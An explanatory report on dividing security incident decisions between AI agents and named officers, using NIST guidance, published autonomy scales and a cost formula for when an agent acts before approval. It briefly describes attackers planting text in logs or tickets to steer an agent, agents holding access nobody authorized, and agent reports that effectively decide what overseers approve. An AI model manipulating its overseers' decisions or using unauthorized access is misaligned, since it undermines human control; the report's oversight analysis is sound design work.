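# Dividing incident response decisions between AI agents and named officers

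## The decisions inside an incident and who has made them

Incident response is the work an organization does when an attack or a failure harms its computer systems, or is about to. Staff establish what happened, limit the damage, remove the cause and restore services. This work requires deciding whether the alarm is real, how bad the damage is, which machines to cut off and whether to stop a service that customers depend on. People have made most of these decisions, but researchers and security companies now build AI systems that can investigate an alarm and act on what they find. An organization therefore has to settle which decisions these systems may make and which belong to a particular person.

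An incident is an event that harms or imminently threatens an organization's systems, data or services. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure. A cybersecurity incident, in wording taken from a 2014 federal statute, is an event that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks law or security policy, or imminently threatens to do so. This report uses the wider definition because an outage with no attacker, or damage by the organization's own AI software,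 requires someone to make many of the same decisions, which makes it more useful for questions of authority.

At 02:10, a hypothetical payments company receives an alert that someone is using an administrator's credentials on a laptop to reach the payment gateway, which passes merchants' card payments to the banks. The company can isolate the laptop, which disconnects one person, or disconnect the gateway, which stops the payments. Nobody can tell from the alert alone whether the administrator is working late or a thief has the password. If it is a thief, isolating the laptop may not be enough, since the same credentials might work from another machine.

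### AI agents and scripted playbooks

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and can use tools to read from or change other systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and compared those of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and keep control over how they do the task. A plain script can also accomplish a task independently, so OpenAI's definition does little to separate agents from the automation that security teams have had for years. Anthropic's definition does separate them, because it requires the model to choose the steps.

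That older automation starts from the playbook, which Nelson and colleagues describe as giving people concrete steps to perform in a given scenario. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms automate these steps. When a certain kind of alert arrives, for example, the platform might look up the address, open a ticket and disable the account. *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes these platforms as centred on action. They coordinate the response but leave out the reasoning that precedes and justifies it, which someone already did when writing the playbook.

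Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls a system an "agent" if the model decides what to do next and a "workflow" if models and tools follow "predefined code paths", so software can contain a language model without being an agent. At the payments company, a scripted playbook might end any administrator session that starts at night from an unfamiliar device, then page an engineer, whether the user was the thief or the administrator. An agent with the same alert might compare the login with earlier ones, read the list of programs running on the laptop, check what the session had done on the gateway, and choose an action based on what it found. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, draws the same contrast between attack tools. An old web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches known signatures, whereas an agent picks the parts that look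 promising, writes its own exploit, runs it and interprets the outcome.

A manager who approves a script has in effect decided in advance which actions will run under which triggers, while approving an agent hands over the choice among actions. *AgentSOC* (2026), a framework for automating security operations, falls between the two. It builds each response from a small set of named actions, including revoking a session, restricting privileges, quarantining access and merely monitoring, and combines them according to context "rather than a fixed template". Whoever approves such a system can know every action in the set without knowing which combination will run in a given incident. The framework sends plans with a high projected business impact to human analysts and lets lower-risk plans go ahead. This divides authority between software and people, but the check that sorts the plans is itself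 part of the software.

An organization gives up predictability when it uses an agent instead of a fixed workflow. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps, and they warn that an agent's errors can compound from one step to the next. Incidents contain both kinds of task. Mayoral-Vilches warns that a buyer who mistakes an automated tool for an autonomous one may reduce human oversight just when an attacker is looking for situations that the tool's designers never considered. His example is XBOW, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, although their own security team reviewed its reports before submitting them to the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. His 2025 ranking of what such tools can do is dated, but it is still worth checking whether a tool's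 label matches how decisions are actually divided. A company can also make the opposite mistake and approve an agent as if it were a playbook, which gives the agent decisions that the company never listed.

### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Decision authority is the right to make a decision that others carry out without further permission. A named officer is a specific person, with a specific deputy, who holds that right for a given decision. "The security team" is not a named officer, because the engineer on duty at 02:10 would have six telephone numbers to ring instead of one.

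The autonomy level describes how independently an AI agent may use the authority it has, from advising to acting alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they insist that developers choose it. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a modest one can run unattended on a narrow task. Their scale has five levels, which they name after what the person does:

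- As an operator, the person directs the work and calls on the agent for particular pieces of it.
- As a collaborator, the person shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work.
- As a consultant, the person gives direction and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the person signs off consequential actions before the agent takes them.
- As an observer, the person monitors and can intervene.

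Suppose the payments company sets laptop isolation at the approver level. The agent prepares the isolation and waits for an officer to approve or refuse it, so the officer holds the decision authority. At the observer level, the agent isolates the laptop and the officer reads about it afterwards. The agent then holds the decision authority, and the officer keeps the right to reverse the isolation.

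Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives agency its own scale, from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to changes in authoritative records that are hard to undo. An agent that watches the gateway's logs without supervision has high autonomy but no authority over the gateway. Access is separate from both. If an engineer once gave that agent an administrator's key for convenience, it can disconnect the gateway even though nobody authorized it to. An organization that checks only autonomy settings or only its written policy will miss this.

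Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it stays with people and organizations. As Safin and Balta point out, the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and harder to trace as agents act more independently. If an agent wrongly disconnects the gateway, someone at the company has to explain to the merchants both the disconnection and the earlier choice to let software make that decision.

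### The NIST life cycle and its roles

NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, the guide by Nelson and colleagues, appeared in April 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the series back to 1991. The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team usually finished handling one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

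Revision 3 replaces the circle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting strategy and policy, understanding the organization's risks, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident response itself. Organizations use lessons from all six to improve continuously, often as soon as they learn them rather than after recovery ends. Govern matters most for dividing authority. Under it, Nelson and colleagues recommend that organizations document every incident response role in policy and give each party the authority its responsibilities require. Elsewhere they note that most incident response policies specify which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down technology assets.

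The guide lists many roles because, in its account, incident response is no longer the work of one team. Incident handlers verify that an incident has occurred, collect and analyse evidence, set priorities and act to limit damage. They may be employees, contractors or outsiders on call. Asset owners, who are responsible for particular systems, data or business processes, can advise on what to save first. Engineers, lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and building security also take part. Senior leaders supervise the work and pay for it, and the guide adds that they "may have decision-making authority" over the most disruptive steps, such as turning off a critical service or building it again from scratch.

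The word "may" in that sentence leaves the matter to each organization, which is reasonable in a guide for organizations of every size. But a company that only copies the list of roles into its policy will not know at 02:10 whether the engineer on duty can disconnect the gateway or has to wake an executive.

Many organizations put one person, the incident commander, in charge of the response. The role comes from the emergency services. The commander sets objectives and priorities, assigns people and resources, and may hand over to a more senior or better qualified officer who arrives later. Nelson and colleagues suggest only that organizations consider having an "incident lead" for each incident. Running the response does not in itself give someone the right to stop a production service.

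The guide's roles do not include an AI agent. The closest role is the outside service provider, which often has privileged access to the organization's systems and may notice an attack before the customer does. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to define the provider's authority to act on the organization's behalf, including whether it may make operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident. They also want the organization to allow for the possibility that the provider is itself compromised. Both precautions apply fairly well to an AI agent, but the contract does not, because an agent cannot be a party to it or pay damages as a company can.

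NIST has started to address this gap, but in 2026 organizations still have no settled official template for dividing decisions between AI agents and officers. In slides for a workshop, NIST staff set out two planned lines of work, one on responding to attacks on AI systems and one on AI misuse and malfunction. The workshop programme also included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents.

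Evidence on who decides in practice is thin. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports one study of working security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's alerts, in which language models mostly assisted analysts and seldom made decisions. That finding reflects the tools and habits of its period and doesn't establish a limit on what current agents can do. It also doesn't mean that people made every decision, because conventional security software already carries out some containment on its own, with NIST's approval. Nelson and colleagues also tell organizations to rely on technical tools to reduce recorded events to a subset that people can review, so software has long helped determine what analysts see first.

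### Eight decisions

An organization cannot sensibly assign "incident response" as a whole to an agent or to an officer, because its decisions need different evidence, have different timescales and go wrong in different ways. Eight decisions cover most serious incidents. Vulnerability assessment means judging whether a weakness exists and whether someone can exploit it in this organization's systems. Impact analysis means judging what the incident has harmed or could harm, and how badly. Containment stops an incident from spreading, and remediation removes its cause. Production shutdown means deliberately stopping a live service or process that customers or operations depend on. The other three decisions are declaring the incident, returning systems to service and notifying outsiders.

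In the table, a "wrong yes" means acting or raising the alarm without good reason, and a "wrong no" means holding back when there was reason to act. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for an intrusion in progress.

| Decision | Question | Evidence needed | Deadline | Harm from a wrong yes | Harm from a wrong no | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the incident | Do these events meet the organization's criteria? | The alert, related logs, known false alarms | Minutes | Staff drop other work; trust in alerts falls | The intruder works unopposed | Yes, apart from the hours spent |
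| Vulnerability assessment | Is there a weakness, and can someone exploit it here? | Software versions, configuration, network paths, a safe test | Minutes if an attack is under way, otherwise hours or days | An urgent repair or shutdown for nothing | An open route that everyone believes closed | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Impact analysis | What has the incident harmed, what could it harm, how badly? | Inventories of systems and data, access logs, signs of compromise on other machines | A first estimate in minutes, then revisions | A response out of proportion | Damage continues where nobody looks | Yes, until someone acts on it |
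| Containment | Should this machine, account or connection be cut off now? | Signs of hostile use, what depends on the target, whether the cut will stop the spread | Before the intruder's next step | False containment: a harmless user or service loses access | The incident spreads | Usually, though lost working time stays lost |
| Remediation | What removes the cause, and is the repair safe? | Root cause, a list of affected systems, a test of the repair | Hours to weeks | The repair breaks a working system or destroys evidence | The intruder returns by the same route | Sometimes; deleted data may be gone |
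| Production shutdown | Is running on worse than stopping? | Impact estimate, dependencies, whether a narrower cut would do | Minutes to hours | Customers lose the service for nothing | Harm flows through the live service | The service can restart; missed business may not return |
| Return to service | Is the system clean and working? | Checks on backups and restored systems, removal of the cause, the owner's confirmation | None fixed; pressure grows with the outage | The intruder or the fault comes back | A longer outage than necessary | Yes, by a second shutdown, but not the new damage |
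| Outside notification | Whom must the organization tell, what, and when? | Facts about affected people and data, laws, contracts | Law and contract set it | Needless alarm, or a false statement on record | Penalties; victims cannot protect themselves | No; a correction can only follow |

These decisions don't follow a strict order. Nelson and colleagues let recovery begin while the response is still going on, and they expect staff to revise estimates of impact throughout. Containment usually involves several decisions. A team may prefer to watch an intruder for a while to learn what else is compromised, and some organizations do this by redirecting the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated copy of an environment. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to talk to their lawyers before trying this, because delaying containment gives the attacker time to gain further access or reach other systems.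 Teams also have to choose between an emergency workaround lasting some hours, a temporary one lasting two weeks, and a permanent change.

An organization can write criteria for other decisions in the table in advance. It can declare an incident when events meet a stated definition, after allowing for known false positives. It can start recovery when stated conditions hold, after weighing the disruption that recovery will cause. Before a restored system goes back into production, Nelson and colleagues want staff to check it for signs of compromise, remedy the root cause and verify the restoration. They also want system owners to help confirm that operations are back to normal. They ask that the plan include criteria for notifying police and regulators, that management approve the notice, and that designated people make the contact.

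Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action. It depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, not on who gave permission. An officer's signature can make a mistaken disconnection of the gateway less likely, but it doesn't make the disconnection easier to reverse. An assessment of reversibility also has to include effects outside the system. Reconnecting the gateway might take an engineer five minutes, but a shopper whose card failed at 02:30 has already bought the item elsewhere or gone to bed.

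### How an assessment can settle a shutdown

Nelson and colleagues write that evaluating the overall risk from an incident and giving it the right priority "are perhaps the most critical decision points" in the response. Both are assessments rather than actions such as disconnecting a system. The factors they suggest considering include how critical the affected systems are, how the incident has affected functions and data, how far the observed activity has progressed, who the attacker appears to be, and how recoverable the damage is. They also call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the work, and warn that a superficial search can leave an attack running indefinitely on machines nobody examined.

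These assessments matter so much because each decision supplies the premises of the next. At the payments company the argument for disconnecting the gateway might run as follows:

1. Someone other than the administrator is using the credentials.
2. The credentials allow changes to the gateway.
3. The intruder can use them to divert or corrupt payments before anyone revokes them.
4. Isolating the laptop would not help, because the credentials work from other machines.
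5. So the company should disconnect the gateway.

The first premise belongs to the declaration of the incident, the second to the vulnerability assessment, the third to the impact analysis and the fourth to the choice of containment. Only the fifth line is the shutdown. Suppose the company has reserved shutdowns for a named officer and let an AI agent do everything before that. At 02:20 the officer, woken by telephone, reads that an intruder controls an administrator's account and can alter payments, and that isolating the laptop will not stop the intruder. She may refuse the shutdown, but she has no grounds for refusing, and finding some would take longer than the situation seems to allow. If the agent had instead reported that the login was suspicious and that the logs showed no change to the gateway, she would almost certainly have isolated the laptop and left the payments running. She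 has the same authority in both cases, but the agent's report determines how she uses it.

Suppose that each of the four premises is 90 per cent likely to be true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. An officer who reads four confident sentences will not see that there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them is false. Disconnecting the gateway may still be justified, depending on how much harm each mistake would do, but she should know the odds when she decides. The agent may also have been unable to check the weak premise. If the administrator is doing planned maintenance and the record of it is in a calendar that the agent has no permission to read, the first premise is false and nothing in the agent's evidence will show it. Safin and Balta observe that access to information limits what an agent can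 do as much as its range of actions does.

Their own analysis points the other way on one matter, however. They consider a highly autonomous agent with read-only access viable even under strict compliance rules, since an agent that cannot alter official records has little chance of making a consequential mistake. Their example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. The reasoning seems right for that case, because the reader has days to respond and can look up the statute. In an incident, the reader has minutes and often no second source. A read-only agent that wrongly reports the gateway as lost can lead the officer to stop payments, even though the agent itself has changed nothing in any system.

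Long before AI, executives shut down services on the word of analysts whose work they could not check, and those analysts worked from alerts that software had already filtered. But an executive could ask the analyst how sure he was, or ask a colleague who had looked at the same logs separately. When a single agent supplies all four premises, an early misreading can affect the rest, and questioning the same agent again may only produce the same mistake, better worded. Much depends on things a company can change, such as whether the officer sees the evidence for each premise and whether anyone else has examined it.

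A policy that gives impact analysis to the agent and shutdown to the officer therefore separates the two decisions less than it appears to. The payments company needs an entry for each assessment as well as for each action. The entry has to state which of the agent's findings the officer may treat as settled at 02:20 and which she must get from another source before she disconnects the gateway.

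## Choosing an AI agent or an officer for each decision

For each of the eight decisions, the payments company can choose an agent, an officer, or an agent that must ask an officer first. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the consultancy Dariel, told IT-Online that he matches an agent's authority to the consequences of its actions. He would let it gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval. He would narrow its authority as actions become harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what, and would prohibit some actions. Two managers could agree with this approach and still disagree about the gateway, so the company needs criteria it can apply to one action at a time.

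### Five criteria

Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI that writes, defends and tests software, ranks it above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". If an agent wrongly isolates an employee's laptop, the employee loses an hour's work, but if it wrongly wipes the laptop, the company may lose its only record of what an intruder did. Reversibility depends as much on where the agent acts as on the agent itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, counts a coding agent's change to a source-code repository as reversible, but not a command that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. The company should also test a reversal before relying on it. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a production machine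 without asking first, but only where automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it.

Reach is the number of systems, people or services that an action affects. The same kind of action can vary widely in reach. Disabling an account may lock out one clerk or stop forty programs that use it to log in. An agent that cannot see those programs will treat the two cases alike, so the company has to work out reach from a list of what depends on each account and machine.

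The time available for a decision matters only relative to how long a person needs, and Ghanem defines it as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent reviewer takes. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge whether someone has compromised the gateway, and an intruder needs five to redirect payments, no approval can arrive in time. The company must then either let the agent act within limits it has set beforehand or not automate the action. Notifying outsiders is at the other extreme. A letter to customers can't be unsent, but there is nearly always time for someone to read it first.

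The quality of the evidence covers both how likely the agent's finding is to be true and whether anyone can check it without relying on the agent. A second summary by the agent's model is a poor check, but a database query showing that a session changed a payment route is a good one because it doesn't depend on a language model's reading of events. The attacker may also have written some of the evidence. Agents read logs, emails and tickets, and an attacker who can add text to any of these can try to make the agent isolate the wrong machine.

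The last criterion is who bears the harm. Ghanem's list includes the severity of a mistake but not who suffers it, which matters for the gateway because a wrongful disconnection costs the company its fees and the merchants their sales. If the company counts only its fees, it will underestimate the harm of a false shutdown. It could also underestimate the harm of leaving the gateway connected while an intruder steals from cardholders, because their losses might never appear in its accounts. Slankamenac wants leadership, rather than the security team, to name the processes that the organization must not interrupt.

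### What four published scales make an organization write down

Published autonomy scales differ in how much of this reasoning their users must write down. The scale by Feng and colleagues has five roles for the person, from operator to observer, and users record only which role applies. Zheng and colleagues praise its clarity but object that it has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or for reasoning about the consequences of each choice.

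Their own framework assigns each system a capability level, C1 to C5, for what it could do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5, for what the organization permits. The autonomy level can't exceed the capability level. Reviewers start at the highest autonomy level the system's capability allows and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

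Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4, meaning it can plan and finish a whole job from a stated goal. But it runs at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential steps and can reverse them, because a bad repair can corrupt downstream systems. The second helps oil-field engineers who deal with about 20,000 written field reports a year. It is rated C3 and runs at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can take back a wrongly sized part once it is down a well. These cases show how to use the framework, but they report no error rates for either system, so the cases don't establish that the chosen levels were right.

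The scale fits incident response awkwardly. An A1 agent carries out a small task when a person calls it, while an A2 agent only advises, so an agent that isolates a laptop when an analyst presses a button ranks below one that can only write reports. The framework also mainly rates whole systems, although Zheng and colleagues allow individual workflows to advance separately.

In Ghanem's method, the organization rates each action on consequence, reversibility, urgency, verifiability and exposure to attackers, and records what it counts as high or low. A rule then uses these ratings to set the highest level of autonomy the agent may have for that action. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the agent proposes what to do. At L2 the agent acts once a person has approved that particular action. At L3 it acts within preset limits while a person can veto, and at L4 people learn what it did afterwards,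 if at all. Sorting alerts can reach L4, and blocking an address for a fixed period can reach L3. People always decide whether to change the limits, retrain a detection model or accept the remaining risk. The organization must also name an owner who is accountable for outcomes at every level. Ghanem reports no experiment. Because each organization sets its own thresholds, two companies can apply the rule to the same action and reach different levels.

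This rule has a gap when applied to the gateway. Disconnecting the gateway has serious consequences, but an engineer can reconnect it in five minutes, and the decision may be urgent. If it is, L2 doesn't fit, because it requires enough time for an informed review. L3 fits because the rule allows it for any action that is both reversible and urgent, however serious a mistake would be. The company could therefore follow the rule correctly and still let an agent stop every merchant's sales without asking, unless the owner's written limits prevented it.

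*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI for running online services and covers outages more than attacks. It defines a system's authority as the strongest thing the system does without a new human decision. L0 systems score data, L1 systems advise, and L2 systems choose their own queries but change nothing. An L3 system carries out a bounded action that a person has approved. An L4 system detects a problem, investigates it and takes reversible actions that a person approved in advance. Each level has minimum safeguards. L3, for instance, needs a preview of the action and a way to undo it, and L4 also needs a trial on a small part of the service, a check of the result and a kill switch.

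This is the only one of the four scales that requires an organization to record how good its evidence is. Grades run from E0, an untested idea, to E4, a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and side effects. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen were at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. Neither of the L4 systems had E4 evidence: one had a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the other had a set of benchmarks. The audit covers published systems, and companies may run unpublished systems that act more independently, but a buyer will find very little outcome evidence for agents with authority to act.

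The table lines up the levels by what the agent does. The matches are approximate.

| What the agent does | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Ghanem | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises; a person acts | Operator | A2 | L1 | L1, or L2 if it chooses its own queries |
| Acts after a person approves each action | Operator | A3 | L2 | L3 |
| Acts within limits set beforehand; a person can stop it | Approver if consequential actions still need sign-off, otherwise Observer | A3 if reversible, otherwise A4 | L3 | L4 |
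| Acts alone under a general policy | Observer | A5 | L4 | No separate level |

A supplier who offers "level 3 autonomy" could mean an agent that asks for approval before every action or one that never asks. The payments company should describe the agent's behaviour in words, such as "isolates one laptop without asking".

Much of this work descends from human-factors research on automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlling undersea machines included a ten-step scale from full human control to full automation, and Zheng and colleagues still cite the report. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions that a designer could automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ghanem adapts their model but keeps only the last two functions. The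 payments company also needs levels of automation for analysis, since its record has an entry for each assessment.

### How fast attackers move after entry

The time available for a decision depends partly on how fast the attacker moves, and most current figures on this come from companies that sell security products. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting and isolating compromised machines, measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to another. Breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. The company calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one of the company's cases.

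Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 cases that the company's responders handled. It measures the time until data leave the network, and gives 72 minutes for "the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that this figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions between October 2024 and September 2025, and that the previous year's figure was 285 minutes. Most of the intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for containing threats with AI, recommends using AI to contain them "at machine speed".

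*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response and consulting business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). This figure measures how criminals divide their work. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start immediately, but damage doesn't necessarily follow within 22 seconds. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time intruders stay before anyone detects them, rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities.

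All three companies profit if buyers conclude that people respond too slowly. Their figures may still be accurate, but they come from the companies' own cases, which probably under-represent attacks that failed early. The companies also measure time from entry, whereas an officer's response time starts at the alert. If the alert arrives 25 minutes after entry, an intruder at CrowdStrike's average pace moves to another machine four minutes later. An officer who takes 20 minutes to answer is too late to confine the attack to one machine, but may still be in time to stop the data theft. The figures support quick isolation of single machines much better than they support quick shutdowns.

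Decisions that must be made quickly also tend to rest on poor evidence. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity and access played a material part in nearly 90 per cent of its investigations, and that attackers more often log in with stolen credentials than break in. For a login like the one at 02:10, the company has to weigh the short time it has to respond against its good reason to doubt the alert.

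### When an agent should act before approval

A little arithmetic makes the comparison explicit. Suppose the company has decided that an action is right if the intrusion is real. The agent can take it at once, or ask the officer and wait. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the alert is true.
- *r* is the loss per minute that the action would prevent if the alert is true.
- *d* is the approval delay in minutes.
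- *F* is the cost of taking the action on a false alarm.
- *c* is the share of false alarms that the officer would catch.

If the agent acts at once, the company pays only when the alarm is false. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If the agent waits for the officer to decide, a true alarm causes a loss of *r* × *d*, where *r* is the rate of loss and *d* is the time she takes. A false alarm causes no loss if she catches it and a loss of *F* if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true and *c* is the probability that she catches a false one, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *r* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × *F*.

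Acting at once is cheaper when the first cost is below the second. Subtracting (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × *F* from both sides leaves the rule that the agent should act before approval when

*p* × *r* × *d* > *c* × (1 − *p*) × *F*

The left side is what waiting is expected to cost, and the right side is what the officer's check is expected to save.

In this example with invented figures, the alert at 02:10 is 90 per cent likely to be true, an intruder causes $2,000 of damage a minute, and the officer takes 20 minutes to answer but catches every false alarm. Waiting for her costs an expected 0.9 × $2,000 × 20, or $36,000. If wrongly isolating the laptop costs $500, her check saves an expected 0.1 × $500, or $50, so the agent should isolate the laptop at once. The agent should ask before disconnecting the gateway if doing so wrongly costs $600,000, because her check then saves $60,000, more than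 the cost of waiting.

Dividing the right side by *p* × *r* gives the break-even delay, the longest wait worth accepting. It is under two seconds for the laptop and 33 minutes for the gateway, so an officer who usually answers in 20 minutes is worth asking about the gateway. If she catches only 60 per cent of false alarms, because she is tired or sees only the agent's summary, the break-even delay falls to 20 minutes and the company gains nothing by asking her. If she approves everything, *c* is zero and asking her only delays the response.

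Even when *c* is low, the company can leave the gateway with the officer and try to raise *c* or shorten the delay. At these figures, raising *c* from 0.6 to 1 is worth $24,000 per alert, and cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 5 lowers the cost of waiting from $36,000 to $9,000. Giving the officer better evidence, or having someone awake at night, may cost less than the agent's mistakes.

It can also let the agent take the cheap action first. Suppose isolating the laptop lowers *p*, the chance that an intruder is still reaching the gateway, from 90 to 50 per cent. Waiting 20 minutes for an answer about the gateway then costs $20,000, and the officer's check saves $300,000. She could take five hours before the delay cost more than her check saved. This works only if the company recalculates *p* after the isolation, because an agent still using 90 per cent would treat the gateway as urgently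 as before.

### Testing the assumptions

The rule needs a calibrated *p*. For example, nine in ten of the alerts that the agent rates at 90 per cent must turn out to be true. The next table keeps the other gateway figures and changes only *p*.

| Chance the alert is true | Cost of waiting 20 minutes | Saving from the officer's check | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | $26,400 | $204,000 | 155 minutes |
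| 80% | $32,000 | $120,000 | 75 minutes |
| 90% | $36,000 | $60,000 | 33 minutes |
| 95% | $38,000 | $30,000 | 16 minutes |
| 98% | $39,200 | $12,000 | 6 minutes |

The choice between agent and officer changes at about 94 per cent confidence, so a small error in the agent's confidence can reverse it. The first row is the earlier case of four premises, each 90 per cent likely. If the agent reported its confidence in one premise as its confidence in the whole case, the break-even delay would fall from over two and a half hours to 33 minutes.

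Checking the calibration takes more alerts than the company is likely to have. Among 100 alerts rated 90 per cent likely to be true, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 84 to 96 true ones, a range too wide to distinguish the third row from the fourth. The company might see 100 suspicious laptops in a few months, but precision hardly matters for them, because isolating a laptop at once is worthwhile whenever the alert is more than about 1.2 per cent likely to be true. Precision matters more for disconnecting the gateway, but the company might see only a handful of alerts that could justify doing so in the same period.

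Correctly identifying the source of an incident doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 500 service faults on which agents named the correct service 76.0 per cent of the time. The score fell to 61.5 per cent when agents also had to trace a verifiable path to the service, and to 20.7 per cent when they had to find every cause. Newer agents may score higher, but a company that checks only whether an agent named the right service will still overrate its reasoning. An attacker who plants misleading log entries can also make an agent's past accuracy irrelevant to the current incident.

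Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept a false-positive rate of one or two per cent among an agent's immediate actions and have someone reverse the false positives by hand. At the two per cent error rate in the bottom row, the rule would have the agent disconnect the gateway too. A tolerated error rate is of little use unless the company also knows how much harm one error does.

Losses seldom build up at a steady $2,000 a minute. An intruder may spend an hour looking around and then copy the whole card database. For a loss that happens all at once, the calculation should replace *r* × *d* with the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens during the delay. If losing the database would cost $1 million and the chance of theft in the next 20 minutes is 5 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000, and the agent should still ask about the gateway.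 If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to $90,000 and the agent should act without asking.

The attacker-speed figures help here only if the company knows when the intruder got in. If the theft would come 72 minutes after entry, an alert at minute 10 leaves plenty of time for a 20-minute approval, but with an alert at minute 60 the approval comes eight minutes too late. If the intruder has already taken the database, waiting does much less harm than the formula implies.

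The value of *c* depends on whether the officer and the agent make the same mistakes. Ghanem treats this problem for software, using a model from earlier research on programs that fail together. For a situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first party makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. The share of situations in which an error gets through is then

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

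The covariance is positive when the first party and the checker tend to err on the same cases. Ghanem proposes measuring the effect with ρ, the number of errors that get past both divided by the number expected if their errors were independent.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the agent's alarms are false, and that the officer misses 20 per cent of false alarms planted as a test. If her errors were independent of the agent's, 2 per cent of all alarms would be false and approved by her. If the company finds 6 per cent, ρ is 3, and she is catching 40 per cent of the agent's false alarms rather than 80. The break-even delay for the gateway then falls from 27 minutes to 13. Taken literally, the rule now favours letting the agent act because its mistakes are persuasive. This happens because the rule compares only two options. The company would do better to give the officer a source of evidence that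 the agent hasn't already interpreted.

A second AI agent might do the checking faster, but it may make the same errors as the first. Ghanem describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs. Voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the reduction would have been far larger if the errors had been independent. Because the experiment tested programs rather than alerts, it gives a reason to measure ρ for a pair of security agents but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

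Errors can also repeat across alerts. If a faulty detection update flags 300 call centre laptops, the formula will favour isolating each one, and the call centre will have to stop work. The formula assesses each action separately, so it doesn't account for their combined effect. This is one reason to cap the number of actions in the agent's operating envelope.

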